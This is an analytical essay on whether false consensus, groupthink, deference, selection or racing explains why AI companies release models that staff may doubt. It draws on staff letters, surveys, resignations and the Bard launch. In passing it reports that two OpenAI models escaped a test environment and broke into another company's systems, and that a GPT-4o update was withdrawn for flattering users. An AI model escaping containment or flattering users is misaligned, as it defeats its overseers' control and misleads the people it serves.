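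The symptoms instead formed two clusters. Rationalization, self-censorship and pressure on dissenters correlated with more defective decision-making (0.44). The sense of morality, unanimity and invulnerability correlated with less defective decision-making (−0.41) and better reported performance (0.47). Choi and Kim suggest that confidence may help a team carry out its decisions. They also warn that a team that has come through a crisis may remember itself as more united than it was.

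Their questionnaire shows how hard a false consensus is to detect. The item for the illusion of unanimity was whether all members "completely agreed to the selected solution". A team in real agreement would answer yes, but so would Harvey's family on the road to Abilene. The item for self-censorship was whether most members had held back objections to keep the team united. A doubter who thinks she is the only one would answer no. A team in an Abilene paradox could therefore report complete agreement and no self-censorship.

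### How people come to share a delusion

The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how the members of a group can all see the same warnings about a bad plan and still sincerely believe in it. In the model, nobody pretends to agree, and nobody has private evidence that could start an information cascade. Everyone sees the same news about a joint project and either accepts it or finds a way to discount or forget it. People feel hope or dread about their future, so bad news hurts as soon as they believe it. Denial spares them the dread, but they then act on a false belief.

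Each member eventually receives

θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if she works on it and 0 if she stops, E is the average of the same figure for her colleagues, and α is the share of the outcome that depends on her own work.

An invented example shows how denial can spread. Suppose θ is 6 if the project is good and −40 if it is bad, α is 0.2, and working lowers her payoff by 1. Suppose also that hope and dread count as much as the eventual outcome, that the news is bad, and that anyone who denies it becomes fully convinced that the project is good.

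If her colleagues accept the news and stop work, she is better off doing the same, which gets her 0. If she denies the news, she loses 1 by working, gains 6 from hope and later loses 8, for a total of −3.

If she accepts the news while her colleagues are in denial and carry on, she stops work, but she dreads the loss of 32 they will cause her and then suffers it, for a total of −64. If she joins them in denial, she spends 1, enjoys 6 and later loses the full 40, for a total of −35. Denial is now better for her and for each of her colleagues, so they all end up at −35 when they could all have had 0.

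Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It depends on the colleagues' delusion harming her. When other people's overoptimism benefits her, their efforts make the situation less bad, so she can accept it more easily and denial tends to limit itself. A dangerous model release looks more like the harmful case, because an engineer who can't stop it and will have to live with the results has a reason to avoid thinking about them.

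The model also implies that beliefs spread down a hierarchy. Managers usually affect their subordinates' prospects more than subordinates affect theirs, so subordinates in effect take their beliefs from the leader. A chief executive in denial could therefore have the staff's sincere agreement without intimidating anyone.

Bénabou cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their own intelligence, but he acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. His most telling evidence is that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the housing bubble than were property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. These purchases are better evidence of what the managers believed than how they talked at work, because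 they were spending their own money and would presumably have waited if they had privately expected a crash.

### Whether the agreement is real

The usual distinction is that people in groupthink really agree, while people in the Abilene paradox only appear to. *Group Communication & Decision-Making*, a chapter in a university textbook, illustrates the paradox with a student team that adopts a name several members privately dislike. Bénabou's model fits this description of groupthink well.

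Private doubt does not cleanly separate false consensus from groupthink, because two of Janis's own symptoms of groupthink, self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, imply that some members have unspoken doubts. *Groupthink* (Brady, 2000) retells one of Janis's examples. President Kennedy cited the agreement of his adviser Arthur Schlesinger in support of the Bay of Pigs invasion, but Schlesinger later said that he had had serious reservations and regretted not voicing them in time.

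In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley distinguished compliance, in which people agree in public without accepting the decision in private, from internalization, in which they come to accept it. Esser reports that McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and found compliance in two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and internalization in Pearl Harbor, Korea and Watergate. McCauley also found internalization in the early choice of a military response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which he counted as a separate decision. Esser considers McCauley's analysis a major extension of the theory, because Janis seemed to think that groupthink worked mainly through internalization.

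Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, also in Esser's review, showed group members complying with a leader. In some groups, a directive leader announced a preferred solution early in the discussion. Those groups tended to adopt it, but their members expressed less private agreement with it. Most of the other experiments recorded what groups said and chose but did not compare those choices with members' private opinions.

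The Bay of Pigs decision would be an Abilene paradox only if most of the group opposed the invasion and each opponent believed the others were for it. Compliance alone doesn't show this. Schlesinger may have been in a minority, in which case most of Kennedy's advisers got the decision they wanted, or he may have known that others had reservations and kept quiet out of respect for the president. Asking whether the agreement was real therefore separates McCauley's two kinds of groupthink, but to tell compliance from the Abilene paradox, one also needs to know how many people were opposed and what they believed about the rest.

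Janis thought that groups put real pressure on dissenters, whereas Harvey argued that people often feel pressured by a group to do something nobody in it wants, and that blaming the group excuses them from acting. His mother-in-law complained that the other three had "pressured me into it". Her complaint was sincere, but it was poor evidence of what the others wanted. An employee's report that she felt pressure to approve a model would be similarly weak evidence unless she could say who had pressured her and how.

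Harvey also published a short survey for diagnosing the paradox. Its eight statements cover, for example, whether people soften their positions in meetings and then complain to trusted colleagues that they couldn't say what they wanted. He thought that the more often people answered yes, the more likely they were to be falling into the paradox. But employees whose frightening boss really wants the project would answer in much the same way. None of the statements covers what respondents would choose themselves or what they think their colleagues would choose.

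### Two decisions in the Watergate affair

Harvey and Janis both used Watergate as an example, but it is a poor test between their theories because they were explaining different decisions by different groups. Harvey was explaining the approval of the bugging plan that Gordon Liddy had proposed to John Mitchell, Jeb Magruder and John Dean. Janis was explaining the cover-up that followed the burglary, which he attributed to President Nixon and four aides, H. R. Haldeman, John Ehrlichman, Charles Colson and Dean. Only Dean appears in both groups, and Harvey and Janis could both be right.

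Janis considered the Watergate cover-up his best example of groupthink. The psychologist Bertram Raven had already questioned whether Nixon's men were a cohesive group. Among twelve of them he found little mutual liking, although they were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to belong. Janis replied that only the core of five mattered, and that Dean was still on good terms with Haldeman and Ehrlichman when they made the crucial decisions. McCauley classified the case as internalization, meaning he thought the participants accepted what they were doing. More simply, men who faced disgrace or prison had personal reasons to want a cover-up and may not have needed a group to talk them into one.

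The bugging plan is weaker evidence for the Abilene paradox than it first appears. If the paradox applied, Magruder would have thought that Mitchell and Dean wanted the plan. But he testified that he thought they were as appalled as he was, although he added that he couldn't speak for their states of mind. Unless he realized this only afterwards, he judged their reaction correctly and went along anyway.

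Magruder's opposition is also uncertain. He said that the "scope and size" of the project had surprised him and that nobody was "particularly overwhelmed" with it. But he also said that "we felt that this information could be useful", and someone who dislikes a plan but wants what it would produce may well vote for it in a secret ballot. Herbert Porter, the junior aide who went along with the dirty tricks, mentioned loyalty to the president as well as fear of the group, and loyalty to a leader is closer to deference. Harvey claims only that it is "possible" the White House staff took a trip to Abilene.

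Honest diaries from the week before Mitchell approved the plan would probably show which explanation is right. In an Abilene paradox, each man would have written that he wanted to cancel the plan but that the other two were set on it. If the men had internalized the decision, they would have written that the plan was sound and the risk small. If they were deferring to someone, they might have written that nobody liked the plan but that Mitchell, or the president, wanted it done. The Senate heard recollections about a year after the burglary, and even Nixon's secret tapes recorded only what his aides said in front of him. According to Brady, the management researcher Won-Woo Park argued in 1990 that most symptoms of groupthink are private beliefs or things people do in private, so outsiders can't easily assess them and the best method is to ask the members directly.

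### Other ways to arrive at a yes

An AI company can approve a model that many of its people dislike without either groupthink or an Abilene paradox. Most obviously, its leaders can hear people's objections and overrule them. Or people may be openly split, and someone with the authority to decide settles the matter. In an open split, there is no single piece of advice for the leader to reject, and the losing side knows why it lost. Neither is necessarily a bad way to make decisions. Arthur Elliott Carlisle, a management professor who wrote a second commentary on Harvey's article, thought that good managers must occasionally decide by edict, provided that they have heard all sides.

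Selection is harder to see from inside a company. If people who disagree with its plans don't join, or leave, those who remain may all sincerely agree. Even if they answered a survey honestly, it would find no hidden opposition, because the people who disagree work elsewhere. Determining whether this has happened at AI developers requires evidence about their staff.

Pay can change which decision an employee prefers, or only which one she supports in public. An employee with shares in the company may choose release even in a secret vote, because it would make her richer. She then privately prefers release, whatever she thinks of the model. But if her bonus depends only on being seen to support the launch, she might support it in public and vote against it in secret, much as she might if she were afraid to object.

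Companies in a race may all know that every one of them would rather slow down, and still not do it because each expects to lose if it slows down alone. This is easy to confuse with the Abilene paradox because in both cases people collectively do something they say they don't want. But Harvey's family only needed to learn what the others wanted, whereas rival companies may already know that and need a way to trust each other.

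The table includes these explanations alongside three from earlier, fear, information cascades and Bénabou's shared delusion.

| Account | Private view | Second-order belief | What people say | Once private views are revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene paradox | Most oppose the plan | Wrong: each thinks the others want it | They support it | The group drops the plan |
| Groupthink by internalization | Most favour it | Right | They support it | The plan goes ahead |
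| Groupthink by compliance | Some or most have doubts | Often wrong: they overestimate the agreement | They support it, and press anyone who wavers | The group may reopen the debate |
| Mutually assured delusion | Most favour it, having dismissed bad news | Right | They support it | The plan goes ahead |
| Information cascade | Most favour it because earlier speakers did | Right | They support it | The plan goes ahead unless they also compare their evidence |
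| Fear or deference | Most below the leader oppose it | May be right about colleagues and leader alike | They support it or keep quiet | The leader decides, now knowing of the opposition |
| Overruling | The advisers oppose it and the leader favours it | Right | The advisers object | Nothing changes, because everyone knew |
| Open split settled by authority | Members are divided | Roughly right | Both sides argue | Nothing changes, because everyone knew |
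| Selection | Nearly everyone still there favours it | Right about those still there | They support it | The plan goes ahead |
| Pay | Most favour it because they gain from it | Usually right | They support it, perhaps for other stated reasons | The plan goes ahead, with the motives in the open |
| Race between companies | Most would like all companies to slow down, but would not slow alone | Right | They may openly wish for a slowdown | Each company continues unless it can rely on the others |

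Several of these explanations can apply at once. Selection might remove a company's most determined sceptics, and the milder ones who stay might then each conclude that no other sceptics are left. In an Abilene paradox, members could also reveal their private views after the group has already signed contracts and announced a launch date. The plan might then survive for reasons unrelated to the original mistake about what members wanted.

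### Doubting a model and opposing its release

Each manager at Ozyx, the company with the doomed research project, thought the project couldn't work, so none of them would have chosen to spend money on it. But a sensible person can doubt that an AI model is safe and still choose to release it.

Two advisers can have the same doubt about a model and still vote in opposite ways on releasing it. Suppose each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will cause serious harm. The first considers the harm five times as bad as a successful release would be good. For her the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the expected benefit is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she would release. The second considers the harm twenty times as bad. For him the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the expected benefit is still 0.9, so he would wait.

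If most of a committee were like the first adviser, a leaked survey might show that nearly everyone had safety concerns about a model they had unanimously approved. This would look like an Abilene paradox, but the committee would have done what its members wanted. If they had also told the public they were certain the model was safe, there would be a serious false consensus about safety, but they would still have favoured the release. OpenAI's procedure allows for this kind of doubt, since the company's leaders decide how much remaining risk to accept.

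Conversely, an engineer might be confident that a model is safe and still want to hold it back, perhaps because she thinks releasing it would push competitors to hurry. A survey about safety would not detect her opposition. A survey meant to find opposition to a release would have to ask people whether they themselves would have released that version, on that date and with those safeguards. It is much easier to get people to answer "Are you worried?", and employees who criticise a company in public are often answering a question like that.

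### When the person in charge wants to go ahead

Anyone can end an Abilene paradox by speaking up, but only because the boss privately agrees with them. If the president of Ozyx had believed in the project, a research manager who spoke candidly would have started a real argument with the person who controlled the budget. Harvey admits that someone who confronts a group may wrongly assume that its members privately agree.

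If a chief executive wants to release a model and the staff know it, they stay silent out of fear or deference, not because they have misjudged what the executive wants. They may still underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts, and objecting in larger numbers might be safer or more persuasive. But if they learned the number, they wouldn't discover that everybody had secretly wanted to wait, because the chief executive didn't.

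Deference is harder to tell from false consensus when staff only guess what the boss wants. The political scientist Paul 't Hart studied the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. Esser reports that 't Hart thought these officials showed "anticipatory compliance" with what they believed President Reagan wanted. If they guessed right, they were deferring to him, but if they guessed wrong and most of them also disliked the plan, they were close to Harvey's family, who drove to Abilene because the father-in-law had guessed wrong about what his guests wanted.

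To tell which of these happened at an AI developer, we would need evidence of the chief executive's private view. Public enthusiasm isn't good evidence of it, because chief executives are expected to be enthusiastic about their products. The president of Ozyx, for example, sounded optimistic in meetings about a project he thought was doomed. Public reluctance isn't conclusive either, because a chief executive who says he would prefer a slower pace may want every company to slow down but still choose to release his own model next week.

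One may also have to know what the executive would have done after hearing the advisers' doubts, not only what the executive wanted on the day. An executive misled by silent advisers sincerely favours going ahead, so Harvey's condition fails, even though one candid adviser could still stop the release.

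## What staff at AI developers think, in private and in public

The Abilene paradox would describe the staff of an AI developer only if most of them wanted slower scaling or a later release, and most of those thought their colleagues disagreed. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks staff both what they want and what they think their colleagues want, either for scaling in general or for a particular model. Other evidence includes a public statement with more than a thousand signatures, off-the-record interviews, employees' guesses about each other, and the reasons people give when they resign. This evidence leaves little doubt that many people at the companies are worried, but it is much harder to tell whether they are a majority, or whether they would want their own employer to slow down.

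### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down now. The statement came out soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another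 AI company, Hugging Face.

Someone can want the option of slowing down without wanting to use it. Seventy signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied along with the list of names, and the comments disagree about whether the time has come:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have people plan one carefully than improvise it in a crisis.
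- Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and wrote that "we may never need it".
- David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

The total number of signatories includes people with different views on a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That fits Hadfield and Sawyer but not Clyde or Gao. Gao does not say that OpenAI should stop by itself, though. He wants everyone to slow down together and thinks nobody is willing to go first. That is the position of a company in a race, which is quite different from that of Harvey's family on the porch.

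The statement was deliberately broad. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, highly praises its wording because people can endorse it whether or not they think it is time to act, and without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity if companies carry on, complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break into other companies' computers today or machines that wipe everyone out later. thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible but thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. However, the more views a text accommodates, the less readers can infer from a signature about what the signer believes.

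### What the number of signatures can tell us

akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about it a day later.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided slightly later counts of signatories by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and its AI division DeepMind, or about 4 per cent overall. These are rough estimates, and the Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind. The Google signatories include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount of about 10,000 seems to cover only DeepMind.

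It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 96 per cent are happy with the pace. Some of them may never have seen the statement. Others may distrust the US government, think the request too weak, or not want strangers to look them up. To see how much this matters, suppose that only people who support the request signed it, and that some fixed share of the supporters did so. The level of support then depends almost entirely on what that share was:

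| Company | Share of staff who signed | Support if 1 supporter in 2 signed | Support if 1 in 5 signed | Support if 1 in 10 signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 20% | 49% | 98% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 4% | 10% | 19% |

The 546 signatures at Anthropic could mean that one employee in five supports the request, or that almost everybody does. They also show support only for building the tools, and the share of staff who want to use them now could be far smaller.

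The figures also don't prove that Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed the statement, so employees there who supported it may have been more willing to sign. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, and its chief scientist signed it, which makes it hard to treat a signature at either company as dissent. Still, dozens of Anthropic employees signed anonymously. A few may have done so before they knew that Amodei had signed, and others may have wanted to keep their names from journalists rather than from managers.

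thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on collecting signatures from senior staff, since far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed. If so, the list is better evidence of what the people who advise on decisions think than of what the average employee thinks. An Abilene paradox would do the most damage among these advisers, but those who signed have put their worries on a public website, where their colleagues can read them.

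### The letter that almost everyone signed

A letter with far more support can be just as hard to interpret. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that within days more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him. The board agreed. From outside, nine in ten employees seemed devoted to Altman.

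Two of the signatures on the letter for Sam Altman's return should have raised doubts about whether everyone who signed it supported him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told board members of her doubts about Altman's leadership, and that she and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had begun to document his actions. Both signed the letter, although Sutskever had helped to fire Altman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that Sutskever came under increasing pressure from staff over the weekend to change his position, and that he apologised publicly before he signed. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may still have had doubts but preferred Altman's return to the collapse of the company.

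Money was also at stake. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" if Altman stayed away. Business Insider later spoke to current and former employees, and two other outlets relayed what they said. One of them said that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat to leave for Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech reported that other staff had felt pressure to sign.

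These people concealed different things. The employee who was thinking of his equity did want Altman back, so his signature was misleading only about his reason. The people who were bluffing also wanted Altman back, but they didn't want to work for Microsoft, though the letter implied they would. Only someone who signed under pressure and would have preferred the board to stand firm was publicly supporting a result he privately opposed.

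The reports don't show that many people signed the letter against their own wishes. A majority of the 770 staff would be at least 386 people. Even if all 70 or so who didn't sign opposed Altman's return, another 316, about 45 per cent of the signatories, would have to have signed despite opposing it. A few anonymous remarks, made after everyone knew how the dispute had ended, can't establish that so many did. They do establish that a person's signature was weak evidence of what that person thought of Altman.

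A signature on "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 is probably better evidence of sincere agreement than one on the 2023 letter supporting Altman. Employees who didn't sign the 2023 letter stood out, because nine in ten of their colleagues had signed and Altman might soon be in charge again. More than nine in ten did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", so nobody stood out by not signing, and a missing signature is very weak evidence of disagreement.

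### Who joins and who leaves

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes how an AI company could select staff by their beliefs about risk without anyone intending it. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. A company that hires only people whose estimates are low enough will have a staff of decent people who all honestly believe the project is worth the risk.

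Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who signed the statement a year later, replied to the post as leogao. He thought selective hiring was "very real". He wrote that many people who take the risk of extinction seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that people who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He guessed that "the vast majority of people at oai" did not take extinction from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) seriously. He added that probably a majority did not really take the idea of such an AI seriously.

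When another commenter asked whether a taboo kept staff from discussing this, Gao said that their silence could be explained without one. He doubted that the average employee of Waymo, the self-driving car company, has extremely strong beliefs about the future of self-driving, and said that for most people a job is just a job. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that newcomers from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' cultures with them. He also thought that OpenAI hardly ever fired people for caring about extinction, and that they mostly chose to leave because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

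If Gao is right that most of OpenAI's staff in 2025 had no strong view about the pace of scaling, then they were not in an Abilene paradox, because they were not hiding a wish to slow down. This is true even if many of them went along with plans they had barely thought about.

An invented example shows how strongly selection can affect opinion among a company's staff. Out of 1,000 qualified researchers, half think the industry is moving too fast. One in four of these would accept a job at an AI company, compared with three in four of the rest. The company hires everyone who is willing, so it starts with 125 worried employees and 375 others. Each year a third of the worried employees and a tenth of the others leave. After two years, about 56 worried employees and 304 others remain. If all of them answered a survey honestly, about 15 per cent would say they were worried, and these employees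 would be right to think they were outnumbered at the company, although the profession as a whole is evenly split.

Two replies to Gao complicate his account. One commenter pointed out that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI, and suspected that it became normal because people with strong views on safety had been put off or pushed aside. That would make indifference a result of selection rather than a separate explanation. Another thought that many employees, rather than being indifferent or opposed, see their company's success as a way to reduce the danger, because they believe that if it failed, its influence would pass to a less careful company. The commenter found this reasoning sensible in principle, but worried that people at so many companies all believed theirs was the one to trust.

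Gao was guessing, and when someone asked what he based the guess on, he answered a different question. He was also describing only OpenAI, before the alarming incidents of 2026.

### What researchers say off the record

The journalist Jasmine Sun has come closer to what Harvey's consultant did at Ozyx when he spoke to each manager alone. In an interview recorded on 4 June 2026, Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had been holding hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI developers, some of them friends and some strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all said they had no idea, that it was a scary time, and that there might not be many jobs left.

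Sun calls this a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses are coming within a few years. The researchers who share this forecast keep building. Their motives, she found, include optimism about what AI could do for humanity, a belief that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does, and a wish to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms. A researcher with any of these motives may dread the next few years and still not want the company to wait.

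Some of what people told Sun in private was more favourable to AI than anything a company would put in a press release. A man at a conference workshop said he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning human beings, might still be in charge after machines had overtaken them. Sun has met several influential people who don't much mind whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that they didn't, though she doubts that most staff feel this way. The Abilene paradox leads one to expect hidden reluctance, but Sun also found some hidden enthusiasm.

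Sun did find one possible reason for reluctant people to keep quiet. In Silicon Valley, she says, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label, and it suggests someone who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. An engineer who wants to wait might say nothing to avoid the label. However, Sun emphasises the effect on careers, where impressionable young people choose to build products instead of working on safety, which is selection again. She thinks technical safety research suffers less from the stigma, partly because eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken about the dangers.

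### Leaving in public

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long post on social media. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name six weeks before he resigned.

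Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is close to what Gao had guessed a year before. He said people at Anthropic understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. In his account, Anthropic's employees know what their colleagues think, and they keep working because they share the belief that someone worse would otherwise win.

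Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He attributed continued development to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

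Coxon left and the other two stayed, although all three think the technology might kill everyone. Marks's remark about seniority complicates the view that false consensus is the main problem. The research manager at Ozyx hid his doubts from superiors he believed were committed to the project. If Anthropic's senior staff are the most worried people at the company, and say so in public, then a junior employee who shares their worries has little to reveal to them.

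Coxon urged other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep working because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. If many of the people he persuades decide to leave, their departures will add to the selection Gao described.

### What staff think of one another

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that works to protect employees who raise concerns about AI. With Coventry University, it has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes industry trivia questions to catch impostors. Its listed topics are the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. AIWI promises a report but does not seem to have published any results.

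The answers could show how much staff fear the consequences of speaking, which is the half of the Abilene paradox that Kanter called the problem of risk. None of the listed topics covers the other half, what staff believe their colleagues think, and no other published survey of AI developers' staff seems to cover it either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of the wider field, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. That figure is only an estimate of danger, and most of the researchers surveyed did not work at AI developers.

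There is no survey, only employees' impressions, and these conflict. Gao guessed that most people at OpenAI didn't take advanced AI very seriously. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote under the 2026 statement that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad that support for the statement was "consensus across labs", though only about one employee in twenty-five had signed it. He may have meant only that people at every major company had signed. These three people work at different companies and spoke at different times, so they could all be right. But each of them probably talks mostly to people like themselves, and a safety researcher who spends the day with other safety researchers could easily show the false-consensus effect by overestimating how many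 of the company's employees share their worries.

Gao is very worried about AI himself and thinks that most of his colleagues are not. He would report this if selection had left him in a small minority, but also if most of his colleagues were privately worried and each thought they were nearly alone. Someone would have to ask the colleagues to find out which is true.

Some signatories did think that people needed to learn each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various companies saw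 "that all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". This comes close to Harvey's view that a group is stuck only because its members don't know they agree. But Klingner assumes that the others agree, and comments such as Sawyer's, on the same page, suggest that some don't.

If thousands of employees had been keeping quiet because each thought they were alone, the publication of 1,134 signatures, including those of a chief executive and several chief scientists, should have encouraged many of them to come forward. The total rose by 90 in about a day, and in September Nolan put it at more than 1,300. This is some evidence against a large hidden majority. It is weak evidence because an employee who saw her chief executive's name on the list may have concluded that the matter was in good hands and that she didn't need to sign.

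## Decisions to release a model, tested case by case

An engineer who would like the whole industry to slow down may still have wanted her own company to release its latest model. So we have to look at particular launches to find out whether a false consensus has ever led a company to release a model. For each launch, we would want to know who decided, what they and their advisers privately wanted, what they thought the others wanted, what they said, and what happened when people voiced doubts.

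Four decisions are documented well enough to attempt such a test. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month.

Journalists supplied much of this record by interviewing employees after the launch, whereas Harvey's consultant interviewed the managers at Ozyx before their meeting. The record also underrepresents cases of the Abilene paradox, because a launch tends to become a news story when somebody objected to it and later told a reporter. If every member of a committee kept quiet about their doubts and the model then did no visible harm, the file would show a unanimous approval and there would be no story. We can therefore learn something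 about these four decisions from the record, but very little about how often committees make mistakes that nobody objects to.

### Google's Bard, March 2023

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and then judged it too risky to release. Three people familiar with the process told the New York Times this for an April 2023 investigation, which appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Google more willing to take risks, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, later told Wired that Google gave the team only 100 days to build a competitor, according to Android Authority. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023 and called it an experiment.

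Staff who tried Bard before its release openly criticized it to colleagues. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on screenshots of their internal discussion. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash. In February an employee posted a note to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or were wrong on simple facts.

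The note is strong evidence against pluralistic ignorance among the staff, because anyone who thought they were the only sceptic could read it before the launch. Harvey believed one such statement can be enough to end an Abilene paradox. Google launched Bard the following month anyway. But most of those 7,000 readers had no say in the decision, and a person can agree that a chatbot makes things up without wanting to hold it back. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others believed the public should get new technology early so that their feedback could improve it.

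In March, two reviewers from Google's Responsible Innovation group also objected, submitting a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had decided on a "limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards. Mammoth Times' *Former Google employee* also makes the allegation against her, attributing it to an anonymous source. That article appeared after Google had renamed Bard "Gemini", long after the Times report, so it may not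 be independent confirmation.

If Gennai is right, those senior leaders made the decision. The best clue to the pressure on them is a recording, reviewed by the Times, in which Gennai describes an earlier meeting to her staff. At that meeting, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

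Walker did ask for concerns, though he made it fairly clear what the answer should be. Any executive who preferred to wait now knew what the chief executive wanted, whereas everyone on the porch in Coleman was guessing what the others wanted. Unless Walker had misread Pichai, deference explains the executives' agreement better than a mistake about one another's wishes would. Gennai may have been deferring too. In December she had told her group that a product's score for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might need to reach only 80 or 85 per cent for a launch, while child safety still had to reach 100. She may have thought this a sensible compromise or been anticipating what her superiors would accept.

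The Bard launch looks most like a case of leaders overruling objections. Reviewers objected in writing, thousands of employees could see that colleagues had objected, and senior leaders went ahead. The objections had some effect, since Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. Some employees also kept quiet. Safety and ethics staff said that the company had told them not to get in the way of AI products, and that speaking up had become futile. Several employees thought that new rules for the company's mailing lists were a way of policing speech. But people who keep quiet because they expect managers to ignore them have not necessarily misjudged what their colleagues want.

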